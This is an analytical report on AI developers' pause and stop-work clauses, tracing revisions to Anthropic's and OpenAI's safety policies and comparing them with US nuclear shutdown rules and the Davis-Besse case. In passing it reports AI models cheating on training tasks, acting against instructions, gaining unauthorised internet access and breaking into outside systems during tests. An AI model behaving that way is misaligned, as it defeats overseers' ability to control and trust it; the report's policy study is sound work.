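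The same record suggests that the clauses do little to constrain developers. No pause clause would have stopped Amodei from releasing Mythos in April if he had decided to. None of these pauses shows what Anthropic would do if stopping meant falling clearly behind.

The second reading is stronger for Anthropic's current policy than for pause clauses in general, because a clause is more likely to matter when it covers the danger that arises. Most of the stops in 2026 followed from models' hacking ability or from models exceeding their instructions. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, but OpenAI's does, and OpenAI cited that threshold when it restricted work on Astra.

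Stop-work clauses can also influence a decision without compelling it. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He delayed its release for almost a week of tests, despite pressure from competitors and an unfinished funding round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. The policy at that time would have required stronger safeguards, a weakened model or a postponed release if the model had reached ASL-3, but the tests showed that it had not. Amodei chose to wait, but the policy had given his staff a specific question to raise and set out what would follow from the answer.

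### Stops and delays in 2025 and 2026

The table includes government-imposed stops, because they also took models out of use.

| Date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Pause clause cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Possible help with biological weapons | No, though the policy set the level the tests checked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: a Mythos Preview training run, restarted from an earlier copy | Three days of training discarded | Cheating on training tasks | No |
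| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-level model | About four months, by Amodei's count | Hacking ability | No; Anthropic said its policy did not require it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: changes to training environments, and most new product features | About a month for the environments | Faulty environments and weak security | No |
| Before July 2026 | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Undisclosed | Actions against instructions | No |
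| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days for Fable 5; Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organisations | Government order over a way round the safeguards | No |
| Late June 2026 | OpenAI: wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Temporary | Government request | No |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Hugging Face attack, and later Astra's abilities | A general commitment, cited later |
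| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Resumed by 31 August | Break-ins during tests | No |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | The same incidents | No |
| From 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Until moved to secure systems | Possible Critical cyber capability | The Critical threshold, but not the full halt |
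| By mid-September 2026 | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | None known |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Eleven days, by its own count | Unauthorised internet access | No |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor alignment results | No |
| 30 September 2026 | Google: wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
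| November 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of weights, and alignment | No |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Risk of misuse | No |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days after training, as a trial | To slow self-improvement | No |

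## How have developers changed or reread their pause clauses?

In late February 2026, Anthropic removed a general commitment to pause that dated from 2023, and it had few pause clauses left after that. It did not cite one for any of its stops that year. OpenAI added an exception in 2025 that applies if rivals are careless. It announced another rewrite in August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level.

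Several of these changes came shortly before the old wording would have applied. The timing can have an innocent explanation, even though it looks suspicious, because staff often discover what a clause requires only when they have to carry it out. Anthropic has also issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, so some were bound to come close to an important decision.

### Anthropic's first policy and its 2024 revision

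In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund trace how the exception to this promise grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy gave the example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against.

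Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, widened the exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate the danger. The pause commitment therefore depended partly on rivals well before Anthropic dropped it, although the condition was in a footnote that many readers missed. Anthropic was not close to using the exception. In February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

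The same version downgraded models' ability to copy themselves from a threshold to a checkpoint. Models were probably not close to meeting the old threshold. In its latest tests, Anthropic had used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and models at the time rarely completed such tasks.

Those tasks departed from the policy, which had named a different set as placeholders. Anthropic acknowledged that the old text could be read as requiring a policy update before staff changed the test. It disclosed this small reinterpretation itself and defended it by arguing that the new tasks were a better measure.

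The deadline for testing, by contrast, had already applied before Anthropic changed it. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests. The delay was trivial, and few companies would have admitted it. But the extension was thirty times as long as the delay, and a short grace period would have fixed the problem without allowing models to improve for another three months between tests.

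Two other changes attracted less notice. Anthropic no longer required its board to approve the tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for that to be practical. According to the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2023 policy had also aimed at "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, while the new one addressed only security. That omission looks more serious now than it probably did in 2024, because in the summer of 2026 models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems during tests.

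Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways, since it added the first threshold for AI research and a duty to argue that a model was safely below each threshold.

### Two small changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic dropped a commitment in version 2.1 of its safety policy, dated 31 March 2025, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

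Anthropic's stated reason for the change is sensible, but the change also removed work that was nearly due. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards less than eight weeks later, when it released Claude Opus 4, and under the old commitment it would probably have needed tests for ASL-4 by then.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the activation. It amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

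Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks that get round the model's refusals) than through theft. The few employees who could steal a model would add little to the risk. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI, which does not depend on theft.

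In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a disagreement among Anthropic staff, which Anthropic left out, about what the ASL-3 standard required. Holden Karnofsky worked on the policy at Anthropic and had earlier helped METR develop the idea behind it. He writes that some staff thought even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that one even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network.

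Anthropic said publicly that protection against these insiders was unnecessary. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic also could not have achieved it. Both may be true, but the difference mattered in May 2025, because the policy barred Anthropic from releasing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until they were in place. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic might have had to delay Claude Opus 4.

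### Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that language with much narrower commitments to delay, which depend on competitors. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts with more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

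Anthropic described three difficulties with the old approach. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, as politicians put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. The research institute RAND calls its highest security level, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, "currently not possible".

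Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so it expected the old clause to apply eventually. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold's definition had changed several times by then, so the old clause might not have applied on that exact day, but it was clearly close to applying.

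The rewrite also removed an obligation that was closer to taking effect. Anthropic would have had to make a case about models pursuing their own goals once it crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which it had struggled to rule out two weeks before the rewrite. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry make such a case, and at a higher threshold.

Anthropic dropped its references to cyber operations at the same time, without giving a reason. Earlier versions had listed hacking as an ability to investigate, but did not require a pause for it. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company later withheld because of its hacking ability. Anthropic therefore stopped mentioning the danger in its policy as it was becoming urgent, though nothing public connects the policy change to the model.

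Anthropic released four more versions by July. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had previously been set at AI that significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold lowers the damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but requires a more capable model, one that can replace one of the few hundred specialists who could design such a weapon.

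| Version | Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Was the old wording close to applying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The threshold for self-copying became a checkpoint | Ability at that level did not need stronger safeguards | Probably not |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing interval rose from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for good testing | Yes, Anthropic had just missed the deadline by three days |
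| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not come in neat levels | Yes, within eight weeks |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Yes, within eight days |
| 3.0, February 2026 | General commitment to pause removed | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Probably within a year |
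| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons redefined | To match the threat more closely | No pause depended on it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for AI research excludes steady progress | To identify the start of dramatic self-improvement | Yes, Anthropic said in November that it had met the new threshold |

In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold in the last row, and four months later it still announced that it had met the narrower version. This counts against the idea that Anthropic rewrites thresholds simply to avoid them.

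### OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In the second edition, the pause clause no longer covered several dangers. OpenAI dropped the risk of persuasion altogether, explaining that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its list of risks to study further, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

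It also divided the old category of "model autonomy". It kept thresholds for self-improvement but made self-replication and the ability to work alone for long periods subjects for research. The 2023 edition, which tracked autonomy as a whole, might have covered the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in 2026.

Outsiders can easily miss such changes. In August 2026, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the high-risk areas in OpenAI's framework, sixteen months after the company removed it.

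OpenAI also changed the halt itself, which used to depend on whether a model was still "critical" after mitigation and now lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI called its old method of repeating the danger tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses a tester's requests may still help an attacker who knows how to get around the refusal. But ending the halt now depends more on a document that OpenAI writes itself.

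The second edition also added the competitor clause, and OpenAI must announce any use of it. The framework separately lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, with no duty to announce this. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

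OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no Critical models, so the halt was not close to applying. The rules for High models were closer to applying, since OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High three months later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. The allegation mattered legally because a new California law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

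OpenAI replied that these safeguards are needed only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. No regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation.

The framework partly supports OpenAI's position. According to its table of risks, a model with High cyber capability could bypass monitoring and other controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards are meant for that combination, a model without long-range autonomy does not need them.

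But the phrase appears in the column that describes the risk. In the next column, which lists the safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any High cyber model, with no exception. The plainer reading favours the watchdog, although it concerns how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, not the public release itself.

OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy without reinterpreting the requirement. An appendix to the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one acceptable argument that a model is safe from misalignment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to present its test results in a safeguards report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have judged whether they were enough. OpenAI's reading treats the same results as making that report and review unnecessary. The lost scrutiny matters because OpenAI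 had classed long-range autonomy among the abilities that still needed research.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that the risk described in the table was real. Other models carried out the attack, so it does not prove that OpenAI broke its rules in February.

A company can reinterpret a clause more easily than it can amend one. At Anthropic, a revision needs the board's approval, while the Responsible Scaling Officer may make "judgment calls on policy interpretation". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Neither company has promised to publish these interpretations, and outsiders learned of OpenAI's only because the company had to explain a public release.

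### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of reaching the Critical threshold, and confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later, while the old text was still in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also links the rewrite to Astra nearing the threshold.

OpenAI is rewriting the halt clause at an awkward time, because the clause may already apply. If the new edition specifies a Critical standard, it will fill the gap that made the August decision so hard to judge. If it removes the halt or sets the standard to match safeguards OpenAI already has, OpenAI will appear to have changed the rule to avoid following it.

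OpenAI's practice became stricter. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements, and that the pause would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company announced in November that it trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

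There is also a dispute about who remains to apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The argument for making a pause depend on rivals

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise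 to pause dangerous AI development*.

Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer cannot prove that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would have no convincing evidence to show governments and might seem alarmist. Some rivals would use the pause to recruit its staff and investors. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over any agreement.

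He also thinks the old clause damaged Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, perhaps for years, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. He does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation by letting the company report a danger without having to stop.

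Anthropic might have been slower to make its November announcement if the finding had required a halt, which is some evidence that developers disclose findings more readily when the consequences are weaker. But the new policy made honesty easier by weakening those consequences, so the public got a warning without the halt that used to come with it.

### When does a lone pause lower the total risk?

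The argument about rivals depends on how much risk shifts to them when one developer stops. In a hypothetical example, a fairly careful developer A adds 4 points of catastrophic risk if it continues before its safeguards are ready, and a less careful developer B adds 6. Either can reduce its own contribution to 1 point by pausing until its safeguards work.

If A pauses alone, some of its customers, staff and influence move to B, and this shift might add 1 point of risk or as many as 5. If B pauses alone, the shift to the more careful A adds 1 point. The table shows the total risk in each case.

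| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 4 + 6 = **10** | 4 + 1 + 1 = **6** |
| **A pauses** | 1 + 6 + 1 = **8** with a small shift; 1 + 6 + 5 = **12** with a large one | 1 + 1 = **2** |

A's pause cuts the risk from A by 3 points. The pause therefore makes the world safer if the shift to B adds less than 3 points of risk, and more dangerous if the shift adds more. Anthropic's argument depends on the shift being large.

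How many customers and researchers leave a company that pauses depends heavily on the length of the pause. Few will leave over six weeks, but many might over two years. Karnofsky was thinking of long pauses, because protecting a model from the most capable states could take years. His argument is strong in that case but much weaker against a pause of a month or two. Anthropic could have kept a commitment to pause alone for up to three months and made only longer pauses depend on rivals, but Version 3.0 removed the duty to make short pauses as well.

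Suppose the shift is large, but B follows A's example and pauses with probability *q*. The expected risk is then 2*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 12 − 10*q*, which is below 10 when *q* is greater than 20 per cent. Even a risky lone pause can therefore be worthwhile if it has a moderate chance of persuading B to pause too.

Karnofsky thinks a pause is unlikely to prompt others to act in the current political climate. Williams and Freund are more hopeful that it would be a credible warning and could lead others to act. They doubt a company would have the same effect if it admitted to unacceptable risk in a published report but released the model anyway. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading developer has yet paused for long on its own.

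### Objections to a condition about rivals

A company that makes its pause depend on what its rivals do also judges whether that condition is met. It usually knows little about their unreleased models, and it has a commercial interest in believing that they are close behind and careless. Two developers could each consider the other reckless and continue for that reason, even if both would have preferred to stop.

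Critics also say that a promise is worthless if the company abandons it when keeping it becomes expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi lists commitments that Anthropic gave up, including the one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy. But he concedes that people could easily believe the company had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

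He disputes that revising the policy was easy. He began pressing for the change in February 2025, and it took him a year. The delay shows that the old policy slowed the company's decision to change it, but not that it would have stopped a model.

The two sides disagree more deeply about why the old policy worked. Both accept that it led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes this happened mainly because the company had publicly declared a goal and would have been embarrassed to miss it, and he expects the non-binding goals in the new Roadmap to work the same way. He can point to one early success, the automated search for weaknesses in the weapons filters, which Anthropic finished ahead of schedule. But Anthropic grades its own goals, and it chose them partly because they were achievable. The threat of delay matters most for protections that a company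 would otherwise find too burdensome.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic, adopting broadly similar policies within months of its first RSP. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Anthropic's firm commitment gave the others a standard to match, but Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic's rewrite could give rivals an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting its new reports.

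Exceptions may also spread from one developer to another. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic widened its own, although no evidence shows that one led to the other.

Karnofsky accepts that a developer pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, which he says he has described in a private document. He does not want to commit to them in advance because he doubts that anyone can define them well enough. That worry is reasonable, but outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to conditions it has not published.

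### How to tell honest revision from evasion

Four signs help to distinguish a company that is correcting a bad rule from one that is escaping a good one.

- **Timing.** A change is easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows which model or release the old wording would hold back.
- **Published reasons.** They should be specific enough for outsiders to check, and should include any commercial or practical difficulty that influenced the decision.
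- **Approval.** The person who answers for the launch date should not be able to approve the change alone. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide, although the board can reverse them.
- **Safeguards elsewhere.** A company that removes one protection can show good faith by strengthening another against the same danger.

No single sign is decisive. A company may find a serious mistake the week before a launch, and a board may approve a bad change. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy show how the signs can be considered together.

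| Sign | Version 2.2: more insiders excluded | Version 3.0: general pause removed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight days before the standard took effect | Less than nine months before Anthropic said it had met the research threshold |
| Published reasons | Specific, but silent on whether Anthropic could meet the old standard | Detailed, and open about the difficulty of meeting the old requirements |
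| Approval | The policy required the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust | The same rule applied |
| Safeguards elsewhere | None announced to offset the change | Existing protections stayed, and Anthropic added public risk reports and goals, but it promised less for the future |

Version 2.2 looks worse, even though it changed only a footnote. Anthropic lowered a security requirement just before having to meet it, and left out a reason that Karnofsky's account suggests was important. The practical harm was probably small if jailbreaks were the greater danger. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing an assessment of its security against the old wording.

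Version 3.0 looks more like an honest revision. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up a central promise, and Karnofsky had argued for the change long before the November finding. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an open change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. But the new reports and goals do not replace that promise, since they inform the public about a danger without requiring anyone to stop.

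Outsiders have a better chance of challenging a change if they see it before it takes effect. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish each new version of its safety policy in advance, but version 3.4 allows it to publish changes on the day they take effect.

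## What does nuclear power show about shutdown rules?

AI developers write their own pause clauses and can change them, but the operator of an American nuclear plant needs the regulator's approval to change its shutdown rules, which are part of its licence. These rules work well for equipment that staff can check while the plant is running. They worked much less well in 2001 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operator could not find out whether the reactor was leaking without shutting it down.

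### Limits, automatic trips and minimum equipment

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, and every operating licence includes technical specifications. Engineers take the limits in these specifications from the plant's safety analysis. For example, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes the limit, according to an NRC guide to the specifications.

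The federal rule behind them, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, begins with safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's authorisation. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors give a sample pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch for the cooling system. If a running reactor exceeds this, the operator has one hour to lower the pressure and reach hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot.

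Automatic equipment should act before the operator needs that hour. Its settings must leave enough room to correct a fault, if necessary by shutting down ("tripping") the reactor, before the reactor reaches the safety limit. The gap between the setting and the limit has the same purpose as the buffer between an AI developer's alert threshold and its capability threshold. The gap is much easier to get right for a reactor, because instruments measure pressure continuously, while a developer may test a model only every few months.

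Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment and performance a plant needs to keep running. When a plant does not meet one, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy the specifications permit. The rule requires such a condition for instruments that detect serious damage to the cooling system, for the starting assumptions of the accident analysis, and for equipment that must work in an accident. It also requires one for anything that experience or risk calculations have shown to be significant for public safety, so the list can grow as people learn of new dangers.

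The specifications also set a schedule of tests. The standard version lets an operator exceed most test intervals by a quarter, so a check due every 12 hours can wait up to 15. The same rule would have given Anthropic about 23 extra days on its three-month testing deadline, which the company overran by three days in 2024.

### The clock on a failed diesel generator

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant needs electricity for cooling even when it is shut down. Emergency diesel generators provide this power if the grid fails. When a generator breaks down at a typical plant, the operator has 72 hours to repair it. Within the first 24 hours, staff must make sure the remaining generators do not have the same fault.

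If the operator misses the repair deadline, the usual shutdown sequence begins. The standard specifications allow six hours from the missed deadline to reach hot standby and 36 to reach cold shutdown, when the coolant is no longer hot enough to boil at normal pressure. A plant with a broken generator has 72 hours to repair it, so it must reach cold shutdown within 108 hours of the failure. In explaining a similar condition, the NRC (2001) says these periods give enough time to shut down in an orderly way "without challenging plant systems".

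| Situation | Time to fix it | Hot standby | Cold shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel generator fails at a typical plant | 72 hours | 6 hours after the repair deadline | 36 hours after the repair deadline |
| Both generators fail at a plant with two | 2 hours | Within 12 hours | Within 36 hours |
| Coolant pressure exceeds the safety limit while the reactor is running | None before shutdown | Within 1 hour | Not specified |
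| The specifications provide no remedy for the fault | None before shutdown, which staff must start within 1 hour | Within 7 hours | Within 37 hours |

The time limits vary between plants. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' guide *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a plant with only one working generator may run for seven days.

Even after the loss of both generators, one plant's specifications, in an NRC document, allow two hours for repairs to avoid the risk of an immediate shutdown. Without the generators, the plant depends on the grid for its cooling, and taking a large power station offline can disturb the grid.

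The rule in the last row of the table differs most from AI policies. If something goes wrong that the specifications do not cover, the nuclear operator must shut down. Anthropic's policy, which does not cover hacking, would have allowed a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. A nuclear operator in the same position would have had to stop until it could show that the plant met the rules again.

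This default can be too strict. According to an industry proposal to amend it, which the NRC has published, the default forces a shutdown to begin within an hour regardless of how much the fault matters for safety. An AI developer that copied the rule literally would have to stop whenever a model did anything unexpected. The developer could instead require a short halt for any serious danger that its policy does not cover, until someone has assessed the danger.

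### Lawful ways to keep running

An operator that wants more time can ask the NRC to amend its licence. The NRC publishes templates for common requests. One extends the repair time from 72 hours to seven days for part of the system that sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident. The template comes with a model safety evaluation, so the operator does not have to write the argument from scratch, but the NRC must still approve the change.

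Some plants are also allowed to calculate a longer repair time based on the risk at that moment. In the standard specifications' example, a part with a normal limit of seven days can stay out of service for up to 30 days if the calculation supports it. The operator has to recalculate when the plant's condition changes, within 12 hours at most if the change was unplanned.

Suppose the calculation allows 20 days to repair a broken pump. On day 12 another pump fails, and the new calculation allows only 10 in total. The operator has already used 12, so the shutdown clocks start immediately. The method allows more time for repairs when the rest of the plant is working and less when other equipment fails. A faulty risk model could allow too much time, but the 30-day cap limits the effect of that error.

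In a few cases the NRC issues a notice of enforcement discretion, which means it will not enforce a particular specification for a short period. The operator has to explain why continuing is safe, usually by arguing that a forced shutdown would strain the plant over a fault that staff can soon fix. The notice is a waiver, because the rule does not change and there is a record of who set it aside and why.

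OpenAI could have used a similar procedure in August 2026, when it continued some work on Astra although its policy might have required a full halt. A published waiver would have listed the exempt work, the reasons and an end date.

### Why accident reports give a biased picture

Under the reporting rule in the eCFR, operators must report every completed shutdown that their specifications require, "regardless of the significance" of the equipment that caused it. They have 60 days to submit a written account, according to the NRC. The NRC kept both this duty and the requirement to shut down or follow a permitted remedy in its newer licensing rules, published in the eCFR as Part 53.

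These reports make it possible to count routine shutdowns, which operators carry out under their specifications without waiting for an order. A count of formal orders alone would make it seem that American reactors almost never have to stop. By 2004 the NRC had ordered a running plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. The NRC issued that order in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

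Even a complete count of shutdowns would understate the effect of the rules. An operator that repairs a generator in 71 hours does not have to shut down the reactor, but it may have worked that fast because of the deadline.

Accident reports give a more seriously distorted view of how often operators obey shutdown rules. Suppose a rule requires a shutdown 1,000 times, and operators obey it 990 times and find a way round it ten times, one of which ends in an accident. Investigators will study that one case in detail, and anyone who reads only their report will see a failure and none of the 990 times operators obeyed the rule.

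The bias can also make ignoring a rule look more dangerous than it is, since nobody investigates the nine times when operators ignored it and no accident followed. But it would also be wrong to count the 990 shutdowns as 990 prevented accidents, because most of those faults would probably have caused no harm. A fair test would compare similar faults at plants that stopped and plants that continued. Davis-Besse is famous because of what inspectors found there, so it shows how a shutdown decision can go wrong but not how often that happens.

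The public record of AI pauses has a different bias, because developers do not have to report every pause. Outsiders know mainly about the pauses that a company chose to reveal or could not hide.

### Davis-Besse and the deadline of December 2001

A reactor like the one at Davis-Besse has a steel lid, the vessel head, with dozens of metal tubes called nozzles passing through it. In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. Such a crack could eventually break a nozzle off and let the cooling water escape. The fuel might then melt if the emergency systems also failed.

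On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent operators a bulletin identifying 12 plants whose nozzles already had cracks or were highly likely to develop them. It asked the operators of those plants to inspect the nozzles by 31 December. An operator that planned to inspect later had to explain why its plant would still meet the safety rules. An NRC official later told Ideastream that the date had never been a regulatory requirement (*Regulating the NRC*, 2002).

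By November, 10 of the 12 plants had inspected or agreed to do so in time, and D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan had received a 19-day extension. The remaining plant was Davis-Besse, whose operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway. FirstEnergy told the NRC that an earlier shutdown would be expensive, could affect the region's winter electricity supply, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It also said the specialist staff and equipment were hard to book.

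*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) reports that all six plants of the same design as Davis-Besse had found cracks. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. The plant's specifications allowed no leakage from this part of the cooling system and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding any.

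But nobody had found a leak, because finding one required an inspection and the inspection required a shutdown. Because FirstEnergy had not done the inspection, the strict 30-hour rule did not apply and the plant could keep running.

The NRC can also order a shutdown when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe. Its staff drafted such an order, and the agency's lawyers found no legal objection. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office wrote that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond 31 December without the inspections. On 21 November the order went to the five commissioners who head the NRC.

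The deadline then became a problem. Staff had chosen the end of the year to give plants five months to find equipment and schedule a shutdown, and no calculation showed that the danger would rise on 1 January. In *Revised Davis Besse Order*, an email to an NRC colleague, Strosnider acknowledged that choosing a deadline over an immediate shutdown raised "the issue associated with setting a date". The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later, and staff had no good answer.

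When a risk grows slowly, any exact deadline is partly arbitrary, but without one an operator can always ask for another few weeks. Staff tried to defend the date as a technical finding, when they could have defended it as a limit on how long they were willing to remain uncertain.

### The compromise of February 2002

On about 27 November a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order, and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make it unnecessary. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, inspect every nozzle, and lower the temperature of the hottest coolant from 605°F to 598°F to slow the cracking. It also offered to keep more safety equipment available and assign extra trained staff. It said it could not shut down earlier because the replacement fuel would not arrive in time.

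The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer and voted on whether to accept it or issue the order. Three wanted the order. The manager in charge then asked the narrower question of whether a broken nozzle or another serious event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely.

Changing the question shifted the burden of proof. The draft order had said that FirstEnergy had not shown the plant was safe, but the final vote was on whether an accident was likely in the next 11 weeks. A person could believe both that the company had failed to prove its case and that an accident was improbable. The three dissenters later told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement, and he dropped the order.

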